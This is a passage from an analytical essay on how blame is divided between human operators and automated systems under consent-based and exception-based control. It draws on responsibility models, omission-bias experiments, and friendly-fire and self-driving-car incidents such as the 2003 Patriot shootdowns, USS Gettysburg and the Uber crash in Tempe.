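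Consent-based control can also fail, because operators may consent to actions they would presumably reject if they understood them. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent included a conflict, either because the instructions had incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation carried them out wrongly. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially when they were short of time, and so did not stop the automation from acting inappropriately. They were particularly poor at noticing when the automation had carried out an instruction wrongly.

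The earlier calculation assumed that operators never approve an alert they have not assessed. The pilots' lapses suggest that this assumption may make consent-based control look better than it is. Olson and Sarter did not test exception-based control, so their results can't show which mode is worse.

In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied plans for exception-based control in air traffic management, under which aircraft would choose more of their own flight paths and controllers would deal only with exceptions. The battery operator faces the same dilemma about when to intervene. Three seconds into a 15-second window, he has little evidence that the computer is wrong, and by the fourteenth second, when he has more, he may be too late to press the abort button.

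### How much of the outcome depends on the operator

Counting wrongful strikes does not show how much the operator contributed to them. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose measuring this by how much uncertainty about a weapon's action remains once we know what its computer concluded. The operator's share is zero if no uncertainty remains, and 100 per cent if knowing the computer's conclusion does not help us predict whether the weapon fires.

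The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which comes from information theory. For an event that has a probability p of happening, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1−p)·log₂(1−p).

The entropy H is 0 for an event that is certain and 1 for the toss of a fair coin. If Y is the computer's classification and Z is whether the weapon fires, the operator's share is H(Z|Y)/H(Z), where H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains when we know Y.

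Suppose the battery's computer classifies 200 tracks, 100 as hostile and 100 as friendly, and the battery never fires at the friendly ones. The operator examines all 100 hostile tracks and rejects 10 because of something he knows and the computer doesn't. The battery therefore fires at 90 of the 200 tracks, or 45 per cent, and the uncertainty about whether it will fire at a given track is H(0.45) = 0.99 bits. Once we know how the computer classified the track, the uncertainty falls to zero if it was friendly and to H(0.9) = 0.47 bits if it was hostile. The average is 0.23 bits, so the operator's share is 0.23/0.99, or about 24 per cent.

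Douer and Meyer point out that consent-based and exception-based control can produce the same share, because their model ignores timing. It assumes the operator always reaches a decision, so it doesn't matter whether he carries it out by pressing a button or leaving one alone. In the example, the battery fires at the same 90 tracks in either mode.

The two modes produce different outcomes if the operator runs out of time. Suppose he assesses only 70 of the 100 hostile tracks and rejects 7 of them. The system attacks the other 30 under veto-based control but not under consent-based control.

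| What the operator does | Mode | Hostile tracks fired at | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assesses all 100 and rejects 10 | Either | 90 | 24% |
| Assesses 70 and rejects 7 | Consent-based | 63 | 53% |
| Assesses 70 and rejects 7 | Exception-based | 93 | 18% |
| Lets all 100 go ahead | Either | 100 | 0% |

Under consent-based control, the operator who assesses fewer tracks has a larger share, 53 per cent instead of 24. The increase comes from the 30 tracks he never looked at, where the battery holds its fire against the computer's advice. The formula counts this as the operator's contribution even though he may have been asleep. In exception-based mode, the same neglect reduces his share because the battery does what the computer recommends.

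The last row also shows that a share of zero does not prove carelessness. An operator who checks every track thoroughly and agrees with the computer each time can have the same zero share as one who presses approve by reflex. Douer and Meyer measure what they call causal responsibility, the person's own contribution to what the whole system does. The measure also depends on which tracks we count. If we counted only the hostile ones, the computer's classification would never vary, so knowing it would not reduce our uncertainty. The operator's share would then be 100 per cent in each of the first three rows.

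Douer and Meyer used the model to ask when a human in the loop makes much difference. They assumed that an operator and a computer each receive different, imperfect information about a target, and that the operator combines the two perfectly. They describe the accuracy of each by its sensitivity, which is how well it can tell targets from things that resemble them. If the computer is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share of the responsibility is below 20 per cent. If the two are equally sensitive, his share is between 40 and 60 per cent when both are accurate. It is between 60 and 80 per cent when both are poor, because he has little reason to rely on a poor computer.

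The operator's share also increases if he and the designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. Suppose the designers set the computer to call a track hostile on slight evidence, because they fear a missile far more than the loss of a friendly aircraft. An operator who weighs the two errors differently should rely on the computer less, even if it is better than he is at telling aircraft from missiles. In one of Douer and Meyer's cases, the share of an operator with a third of the computer's sensitivity rises from less than 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

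### What people did with better and worse computers

Real operators do not combine information perfectly, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model on 60 students at Tel Aviv University. Playing quality inspectors in a factory, the students saw a rectangle on each trial and decided whether it came from a group of shorter, intact items or a group of longer, defective ones. The two groups overlapped in length. A coloured square, red for defective and green for intact, showed a computer's judgement, which could be wrong. Half of the students had an easy version with little overlap, and half had a harder version with more. Each student did 100 trials with an accurate computer and 100 with a less accurate one.

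| Student's task | Computer | Share predicted | Share measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The prediction was far off only for the students who had the hard task and the accurate computer. They should have followed the computer nearly always, but they trusted their own eyes too much and did worse than if they had ignored the rectangles and obeyed the coloured square. Douer and Meyer found the same thing in a second experiment with 30 students, where the measured share was 43 per cent and the model predicted 12. When they gave the same students an equally sensitive computer that called items defective on very slight evidence, the share rose to 85 per cent, and the model predicted 73.

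These students trusted the computer too little, whereas Cummings and Mitchell worried that operators with a veto would trust it too much. Both may happen. The students made one decision at a time, saw after each trial whether they had been right, and had nothing else to do. An operator with four drones and a stream of messages has less opportunity to form his own view. The students also had to click accept or reject every time, so the experiment had no default and tests how people use a computer's advice rather than a veto.

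Douer and Meyer also asked the students whether a person helped by such a system "remains responsible for the classification process". The students thought a person less responsible when the computer was better. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.9 for the less accurate computer. For the accurate one it was 5.0 among students with the easy task and 4.3 among those with the hard task. The students' ratings of their own responsibility followed the same pattern, and depended more on how good they thought the computer was than on how much they had contributed.

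If observers of a real strike reasoned in the same way, an operator would get less blame for failing to correct a computer with an excellent reputation than for failing to correct one with a poor reputation. But the students were judging a dull task in which nobody got hurt, and people may think differently about responsibility after a wrongful strike.

### The tennis player who says nothing

Psychologists who study blame usually give people a short story about a harm and ask how wrong someone's conduct was. In *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) described a tennis player who wants his rival to fall ill before a match and knows that one of the salad dressings at dinner will upset the rival's stomach. In one ending he recommends that dressing, and in another the rival orders it without prompting and the player says nothing. Many participants thought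 it worse to recommend the dressing than to keep quiet, even though his aim was the same.

Psychologists call this tendency omission bias. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 21 samples from earlier research and found that people judged harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people judging the act are harsher than the average person judging the omission. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be slight or large. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for people's own decisions. Yeung and colleagues found some signs that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect remained after most of their corrections for this.

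The tennis player's silence resembles a knowing failure to abort, where Rachels and Quinn both see little or no difference in blame between the two modes. Many members of the public would apparently disagree and think worse of the jealous operator for pressing approve than for watching the countdown run out.

A tennis player has no duty to protect his rival's health, but the operator's job is to stop wrongful strikes. Haidt and Baron (1996), in *Social Roles and the Moral Judgement of Acts and Omissions*, varied the relationship between the people in their stories, such as whether they were friends and whether one had authority over the other. They found that social roles affected how people judged acts and omissions, and that the difference between the two could shrink when a role made someone responsible for another's welfare. Yeung and colleagues also found some evidence that a responsible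 role matters, but had too few studies to be confident. These findings give limited support to the argument from the operator's post. They suggest that ordinary people expect more of a lifeguard than of a passer-by, but don't show that people would treat a lifeguard's failure to rescue as equal to a killing.

### Omissions that leave a record

In *The Omission Effect in Moral Cognition*, DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban (2011) suggested that people judge omissions leniently because omissions usually leave so little evidence. If someone pushes a man into a river, there may be witnesses, footprints or a bruise, but if a bystander lets him drown, the accuser has to show that the bystander saw him, understood the danger and chose to do nothing. A failed accusation can harm the accuser, so it makes sense to be cautious.

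In one experiment, researchers described people who could have prevented a harm but instead pressed a button that only registered their decision not to. Participants judged these people about as harshly as those who had caused the harm directly, so the usual difference between acts and omissions disappeared.

The result suggests that an army could change how much blame its operators receive by changing the console, without changing what they do to the pilot. Suppose the battery's screen had a third button, marked "seen, let it fire", that had no effect on the launch. Under exception-based control, an operator who pressed it before the battery shot down a friendly aircraft would probably receive nearly as much blame as one who had pressed approve. An operator who made the same decision but pressed nothing would receive less.

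Automatic logs could have part of the same effect. If a log shows only that nobody pressed abort, an inquiry can't tell whether the operator failed to examine the track, misjudged it, or recognised the aircraft and still didn't abort. If the log also shows that he opened the track at second 4, displayed its flight plan at second 7 and closed it at second 11, the inquiry can establish that he looked. It still can't tell a mistake from malice, because an operator who misjudged the track and one who recognised the aircraft may open the same windows. The button in the experiment gave stronger evidence because it recorded a choice, not just an opportunity to make one.

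Operators who know about the log may open fewer alerts. In *The Omission Strategy* (2011), DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban gave a player the chance to take most of another player's dollar, either by clicking or by letting a short timer run out, which gave him almost as much. Players were more likely to let the timer run out when a third person could punish them, and the third person punished this less than clicking. A battery operator who understands this has a reason to leave alerts unopened when he is unsure of them, because his failure to abort then counts as unexamined and he can say that he was busy. A log that makes it easier to blame operators who look could therefore discourage them from looking, unless inquiries also ask why they left an alert unopened when they had time for it.

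### Launching, cancelling and failing to brake

Stories about strikes and crashes are closer to the case of the battery. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2019) asked people about a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would endanger a child. Depending on the version, a human pilot, an artificial intelligence or an autonomous drone decided whether to launch the strike or cancel it. Cancelling it would protect the child but risk a terrorist attack. Of the participants who were willing to judge machines morally, more than 80 per cent thought that the strike should go ahead, whoever made the decision.

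Participants blamed a human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but for machines the difference was smaller or absent. Malle and colleagues attribute this to the pilot's place in a chain of command. His superiors had approved the strike, so he could justify launching by pointing to their approval, but if he cancelled, he had to answer for the decision himself. People less readily think of a machine as having superiors who share its responsibility.

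Like the pilot who cancels, an operator who aborts a launch interrupts something his commander authorised, in this case by activating the battery. If the track was a missile after all, everyone will know who stopped the interceptor. Omission bias would also protect him from blame if he let the countdown run. Both tendencies give him a selfish reason not to abort, and they are strongest when he is unsure. But most participants thought the strike in the story was justified, and an operator who lets the battery destroy an aircraft he knows to be friendly could not expect the same sympathy.

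In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars when Both Make Mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) gave participants stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have, so the human got more of the blame.

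In some of these stories, which closely match exception-based control, the machine is driving and is about to hit someone, and the person who could brake does not. Participants did not accept his failure to act as an excuse. This is consistent with omission bias, which concerns a person who acts and one who does not, whereas Awad and colleagues compared a person with a machine. An operator who fails to abort might well get less blame than one who approves, but still more than the computer that misidentified the aircraft.

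The comparison holds best for an operator who could see the machine's mistake as plainly as a driver sees a pedestrian. If he was dealing with three other alerts, he may not have made a mistake himself, and the relevant stories would then be those in which only the machine erred.

### Passing the decision to someone else

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) reports an experiment on whether someone can escape blame by letting another person decide. Groups of four played for money. One player could choose an equal division of 5 points each or an unequal one that gave 9 points each to himself and a second player and 1 point each to the other two. He could also leave the choice to the second player. The two players who stood to lose could pay to reduce the others' earnings.

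When the first player chose the unequal division himself, he received most of the punishment. When he delegated the choice and the second player picked the unequal division, the punishment fell mainly on the second player. Delegation shifted the blame, and the prospect of punishment made people more willing to delegate.

A commander who uses consent-based control is in some ways like the first player, because he leaves the choice to an operator. If the operator approves a wrongful strike, the experiment suggests that people will blame the operator. In exception-based mode, the commander has delegated the decision mostly to a machine. It is less obvious whom people would blame in that case, because nobody can punish the battery and the operator did not choose to fire.

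Bartling and Fischbacher measured a player's responsibility by how much the player's move increased the chance of the unfair outcome. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based only on the outcome or on the player's intention. We can apply it to the friendly aircraft in the earlier calculation, although this goes well beyond what they tested. In that calculation, the battery had a 35 per cent chance of firing at a misidentified friendly aircraft under consent-based control and a 65 per cent chance under exception-based control.

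In consent-based mode, an operator who approves raises the chance from 35 to 100 per cent, so the measure gives him 65 points. In exception-based mode, the commander's choice has already raised the chance from 35 to 65 per cent, so the commander gets 30 points. An operator who then lets the countdown run raises it to 100 per cent and gets 35. On this measure, almost half of the operator's responsibility passes to the commander.

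This would support the view that exception-based control moves responsibility, at least as a prediction about punishment. But the measure always assigns 65 points in total, so it cannot describe a commander and an operator who are both fully to blame. It also gives 35 points to an operator who never saw the alert, although he made no choice comparable to the players' in the game.

None of these experiments on blame compared people's judgments of an operator who approved a wrongful strike with their judgments of one who failed to veto the same strike. A direct test would be easy to run. Experimenters could use the 15-second example and vary the control mode, what the operator knew and whether he had activated the weapon. Experimenters would need about 80 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the average Yeung and colleagues found.

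### From predicted blame to deserved blame

Participants in these experiments are told as fact that the operator recognised the aircraft, while a board of inquiry has to infer it from logs and testimony. If DeScioli and colleagues are right that weak evidence makes people lenient, the gap in blame between approving a strike and failing to abort one may be larger in a real inquiry than in an experiment. But a board knows the operator's duties and may have read the rules that required him to watch the screen, which could narrow the gap. Boards also answer to superiors, and the experiments cannot show how far an army would protect a commander by blaming his operator.

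The experiments alone do not settle what operators deserve, because people can hold a correct belief for a poor reason. If we excuse omissions only because they usually leave no evidence, the excuse should not apply when a console records every choice. We would then have reason to distrust our feeling that the jealous operator is less guilty when he watches the countdown than when he presses approve. But Quinn's argument that a person's body would not be his own without strong rights against interference does not depend on why most people forgive omissions.

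The experiments also provide little evidence about the doctrine of doing and allowing, because the tennis player has no justification for making his rival ill by either method. A test of how widely people accept the doctrine would need cases in which the harm serves a good end, such as the operator's choice between the fighter and the transport. Even universal agreement about those cases would support the doctrine only to the extent that people's moral judgements are reliable.

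Sometimes we know that a judgment of blame is mistaken, because the people judging lack a fact that matters. Suppose the operator recognises the aircraft and presses abort with ten seconds left, but a broken wire keeps the signal from reaching the launcher. The log shows no abort, and nine out of ten people who read about the strike blame him. The survey would correctly predict how a board that never tested the wire would treat him, even though he had done everything his post required.

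## Who was blamed when automated systems hit the wrong target

Boards of inquiry, accident investigators and juries have to establish what the operator knew and which mode the system was in. The mode can be hard to determine because crews can change it within seconds and a weapon may have more than one switch that affects whether it fires.

### How crews switch between approval and automatic fire

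American examples include Patriot, the Army's surface-to-air missile system; Aegis, which controls missiles on warships; and Phalanx, the rapid-fire gun that serves as a ship's last defence. Patriot and Aegis have automatic modes for raids that would overwhelm human operators. According to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), both can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the area.

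In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends a target and an operator presses a button to engage it. In automatic mode, the computer launches at any track that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. The crew can put a hold on one track or order all firing to cease. They can also keep the launchers on standby, which prevents firing in either mode. Once someone makes the launchers ready, a battery in automatic mode fires by default.

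Aegis crews can set the default for particular kinds of target. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, explains in *Army of None* (2018) that they write rules in advance about which tracks the computer may fire on. They can require a person to approve each launch or choose a setting called Auto-Special, in which the computer launches at whatever fits the rules. A key-operated fire inhibit switch blocks every launch. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the system automatically sends the target an encrypted identification signal before any missile shot and will not fire if it receives a friendly reply.

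Phalanx can search for and track a target, then wait for an operator to press the fire button. In automatic mode, it shoots at anything whose speed and course match those of an incoming missile, unless the crew press "hold fire". The missiles it is built to stop may be only seconds away, so the crew have very little time to veto a shot.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado seemed to be heading straight for the battery and did not answer an identification signal, so the Patriot crew fired.

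The RAF board of inquiry listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was operating on its own, not that it fired automatically. Its communications equipment was still on its way from America, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The soldiers launched the missile themselves, so the engagement was in effect consent-based. The board estimated they had about one minute to decide. Americans for Responsible Innovation puts the time at under ten seconds, but the board had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage and American witness statements.

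The board concluded that the battery's crew had followed their rules of engagement. It named eight contributory factors, none of which was an error by the crew during that minute. The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad, and were based on weapons from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The battery lacked the codes for one of the identification signals that coalition aircraft used, and the Tornado's own equipment had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The other factors included training, airspace planning and the rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". The published recommendations concern equipment and planning, and do not call for anyone to be punished.

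On Foot's account, the crew did harm by launching, but the board of inquiry put the fault almost entirely with the people who had equipped, trained and positioned them. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Requiring approval before firing gives little protection if operators learn to approve as soon as they can.

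On 2 April, two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew a US Navy F/A-18C back to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). In Scharre's account, the crew saw what looked like a ballistic missile and received an order to make their launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered a launch.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, supports part of this account. It found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and that one of the two aircraft had appeared as a ballistic missile. But the full report is classified, and in the public summary the board does not mention launchers being made ready. It also warns there that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. An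 automatic launch seems likely, but the detail about the launchers depends on Scharre's account.

If he is right, the case fits neither mode neatly. The crew's action caused the launch, as an operator's does when he approves a strike, but they had not decided to fire. The battery's default changed from holding fire to firing while the false track was already on the screen, which left them almost no time to veto. The commander's activation and the fatal launch happened at nearly the same moment, whereas in the running example they are an hour apart.

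The Board's figures give a rough check on the earlier assumption that 2 per cent of alerts were wrong. Patriot batteries fired on nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their targets were friendly. If 18 per cent of alerts were wrong, holding fire by default would let through only four or five missiles for every friendly aircraft it saved, instead of 49. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, so even a very low rate of misidentification could produce several errors. The comparison is loose, because the figures count targets fired on and not alerts, but it suggests that a setting designed for heavy missile attack was a poor choice for airspace full of friendly aircraft.

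The Board drew a similar conclusion and recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Its job was to draw lessons about equipment rather than discipline anyone, and its summary does not mention penalties. Horowitz and Scharre cite the two shootdowns as a real example of an accountability gap. That description fits White's case better than the Tornado's, where the Patriot crew chose to launch.

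### A captain's decision in the Red Sea

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the carrier Harry S. Truman against Houthi drones and missiles when it fired on two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. One missile destroyed the first jet just after its crew had ejected, and another narrowly missed the second. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. The captain decided to engage, which suggests consent-based control, though the Navy redacted much of the investigation before releasing it. It is unclear how long he had to decide.

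Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators found his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and blamed him most heavily. They also criticised people above and below him for missing warning signs, failing to speak up and trusting the ship's technology too much. The ship's identification system had failed repeatedly, and according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch did not know it was down. The ship also had to reduce its radar coverage for a helicopter landing until shortly before it fired.

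Other people had a chance to stop the attack. Eyer explains that a strike group works by "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander may act unless the admiral or his battle watch captain overrules him. This is exception-based control with a human subordinate in place of the machine. After the first report of the engagement, when a voice on the radio was already asking the ship to stop shooting, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. But the ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so he had much less than five minutes to prevent the second launch.

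On the Gettysburg, one officer approved a wrongful strike and another failed to veto it, and investigators put more blame on the one who approved it. Omission bias would predict this, but so would a difference in the two men's duties and information. The captain had to identify the aircraft before he fired, while the battle watch captain seems to have learned of the mistake only after the first launch.

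A senior officer said that the Navy had taken action against all the operators involved but declined to publish the details, so nobody outside the Navy can compare their penalties. The captain left his post in January 2025. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him, but The Washington Times (2025) notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the redacted text does not show whether he was fired for cause. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" building up in the strike group.

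An earlier Aegis shootdown shows that people who approve a mistaken strike are not always blamed. In 1988, the captain of the USS Vincennes approved a launch at an Iranian airliner that his crew had mistaken for a fighter, and all 290 people aboard died. CNAS attributes the error to commanders overloaded by several threats at once. Crew members had told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's records showed it climbing. He had about four minutes to decide, and the Navy's investigation concluded that he had acted prudently given what he was told. He received no punishment.

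The latest major friendly-fire case also seems to involve a person's decision to fire. Three American F-15Es came down over Kuwait in March 2026, and US Central Command first attributed this to Kuwaiti air defences. Sources later told The Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti pilot had launched three missiles at them from his jet, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). The military was still investigating at the time. No published friendly-fire inquiry from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe a launch in exception-based mode.

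### Two drivers who did not take over

Self-driving and nearly self-driving cars are clearer examples of exception-based control. In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to take over if it made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own computer was driving. It had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency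 manoeuvre, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

If the veto window starts with the machine's announcement, Vasquez had a fifth of a second, too little time for anyone to react. But she could have seen the road without an announcement. Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Vasquez had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and she looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. A battery operator usually has only the computer's display to look at, so a late alert is a better excuse for him than it was for her.

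The Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Some months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

A county prosecutor announced in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, but a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Like the gatekeeper who left a level crossing open, she was held criminally responsible for neglecting a duty to watch that she had taken on.

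In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a Florida jury divided the blame between the driver and Tesla. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to stay alert. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake for obstacles.

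The jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, after hearing claims that Autopilot was defectively designed and that the company had not given adequate warnings. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled, and Tesla was the only defendant at trial.

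McGee did more than fail to override the car. He had his foot on the accelerator, which Tesla argued had overridden the automatic speed control and made him solely responsible. He was in effect partly approving the car's course while failing to watch where it was going. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal, so a higher court could still reduce the award or order a new trial.

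Under the old rule of last clear chance, Tesla might have argued that McGee alone should bear the loss because he was the last person able to prevent it. The percentages let the jury hold both responsible, but they divide the compensation rather than the blame. The punitive damages come closer to a separate judgement of Tesla's conduct, and McGee's 67 per cent share did not reduce them.

### Blame under each mode

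| Case | Default | Time to act | What the person did | Whom inquiries or courts faulted | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Hold fire | About four minutes | Approved | Nobody seriously; the captain acted prudently | None for the captain |
| Tornado, 2003 | Hold fire | About a minute | Launched | Mainly planners, trainers and those who set the criteria | None reported |
| F/A-18 over Iraq, 2003 | Probably fire, once the launchers were ready | Unknown, perhaps almost none | Reportedly made the launchers ready | Protocol, training and software | None reported |
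| Gettysburg, 2024 | Apparently hold fire | Unclear | Approved | The captain most heavily, with others | Unpublished |
| Tempe, 2018 | Keep driving | 5.6 seconds from detection, 0.2 from the alert | Watched her phone | The driver, then Uber | Probation for the driver |
| Key Largo, Florida, 2019 | Keep driving | Unclear | Reached for his phone with his foot on the accelerator | The driver 67 per cent, Tesla 33 per cent | About $243 million against Tesla |

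Inquiries put most of the blame on the operator in one of the three cases where the operator approved the action, and in two of the three where the machine would carry on unless stopped. Omission bias would predict the reverse. But this is weak evidence against the bias, because both people blamed for failing to intervene were drivers looking at or for a phone on a public road, while the Patriot crew were fighting a war.

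Six cases are too few to settle whether the control mode affects who is blamed. Even if inquiries had blamed all three people who approved and none of the three who failed to abort, the split could have been chance. If three of the six were always going to be blamed and the mode made no difference, that split would occur once in 20 times, since there are 20 ways to pick three people out of six. Different bodies also judged the cases. An air force investigated the loss of its own crew to an ally, a navy judged one of its own captains, and a civilian jury decided how much a car company should pay.

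The sample is also skewed, because inquiries publish most about disasters. An operator who aborts in time rarely appears in the news, and an army may keep a near miss secret. Commanders also choose automatic fire for particular conditions, such as heavy missile attack, so a difference in blame between the modes might come from those conditions. Isolating the effect of the mode would require many incidents with similar warning times and evidence, some under each kind of control. Armed forces may hold such records, but they have not published them.

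Even so, one counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that the control mode always determines whether an operator is blamed. The Tornado inquiry shows that an operator who launches at a friendly aircraft can escape individual blame, and the Tempe prosecution shows that someone can be convicted for failing to override a machine.

Another explanation fits the six cases better. Inquiries seem to have been harshest on people who neglected available evidence of the mistake. The Gettysburg's captain had enough information, taken as a whole, to know he should not fire, and both drivers could have looked at the road. By contrast, the Tornado had failed to answer an identification signal, and the Vincennes's captain had false reports from his own crew. This explanation is tentative, because anyone who already knows six verdicts can find a pattern that fits them.

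### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, responsibility may fall on a person who had limited control over what it did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, she argues, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and those behind it.

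One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots let the aircraft stall. Public accounts focused on their errors. Elish points out that automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and then returned control to them when those conditions arose. An operator who spends months watching a reliable missile battery, and then has 15 seconds to notice its one mistake, is in a similar position.

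Her idea contains two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that the person blamed had little control and so deserved less blame or none. The second is that blaming that person lets designers, managers and companies escape blame. The Tempe case supports the second claim well. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, although accident investigators had found serious failings at Uber. But she was streaming a television programme when her job was to watch the road, so it is hard to see her as blameless.

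Neither Patriot shootdown fits Elish's idea. The crews were closest to the launches and had little control over the faulty classifications, as she describes, but published inquiries focused on training, software and procedures rather than on the crews. The Tesla verdict is a mixed case. The jury assigned most of the fault to the driver, but it also made the manufacturer pay a large sum for its own part, so the verdict did not protect the company.

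The Gettysburg case lies somewhere in between. Eyer, writing before the Navy released its investigation, predicted that the Navy would blame the captain for the shootdown. He recalled that a naval staff had called officers in this position "the sacrificial captain", and argued that singling one out prevents awkward questions about everyone else. By his account, known faults in the Aegis software had trapped identification messages inside the ship's computer, and nobody had told the crew about the faults. The Navy later admitted that problems with the identification system affected the whole fleet, and it has spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the shootdown.

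Investigators gave the captain the largest share of the blame. He commanded the ship and its air defences, and they found that he had been able to understand and reduce the risks from faulty equipment and poorly prepared sailors. He had far more control than the operator in Elish's crumple zone. If the undisclosed faults were as serious as Eyer believes, though, the captain could not have allowed for all of them, and some of his blame belongs to the people who delivered the software. The Navy has not published what, if anything, happened to them.
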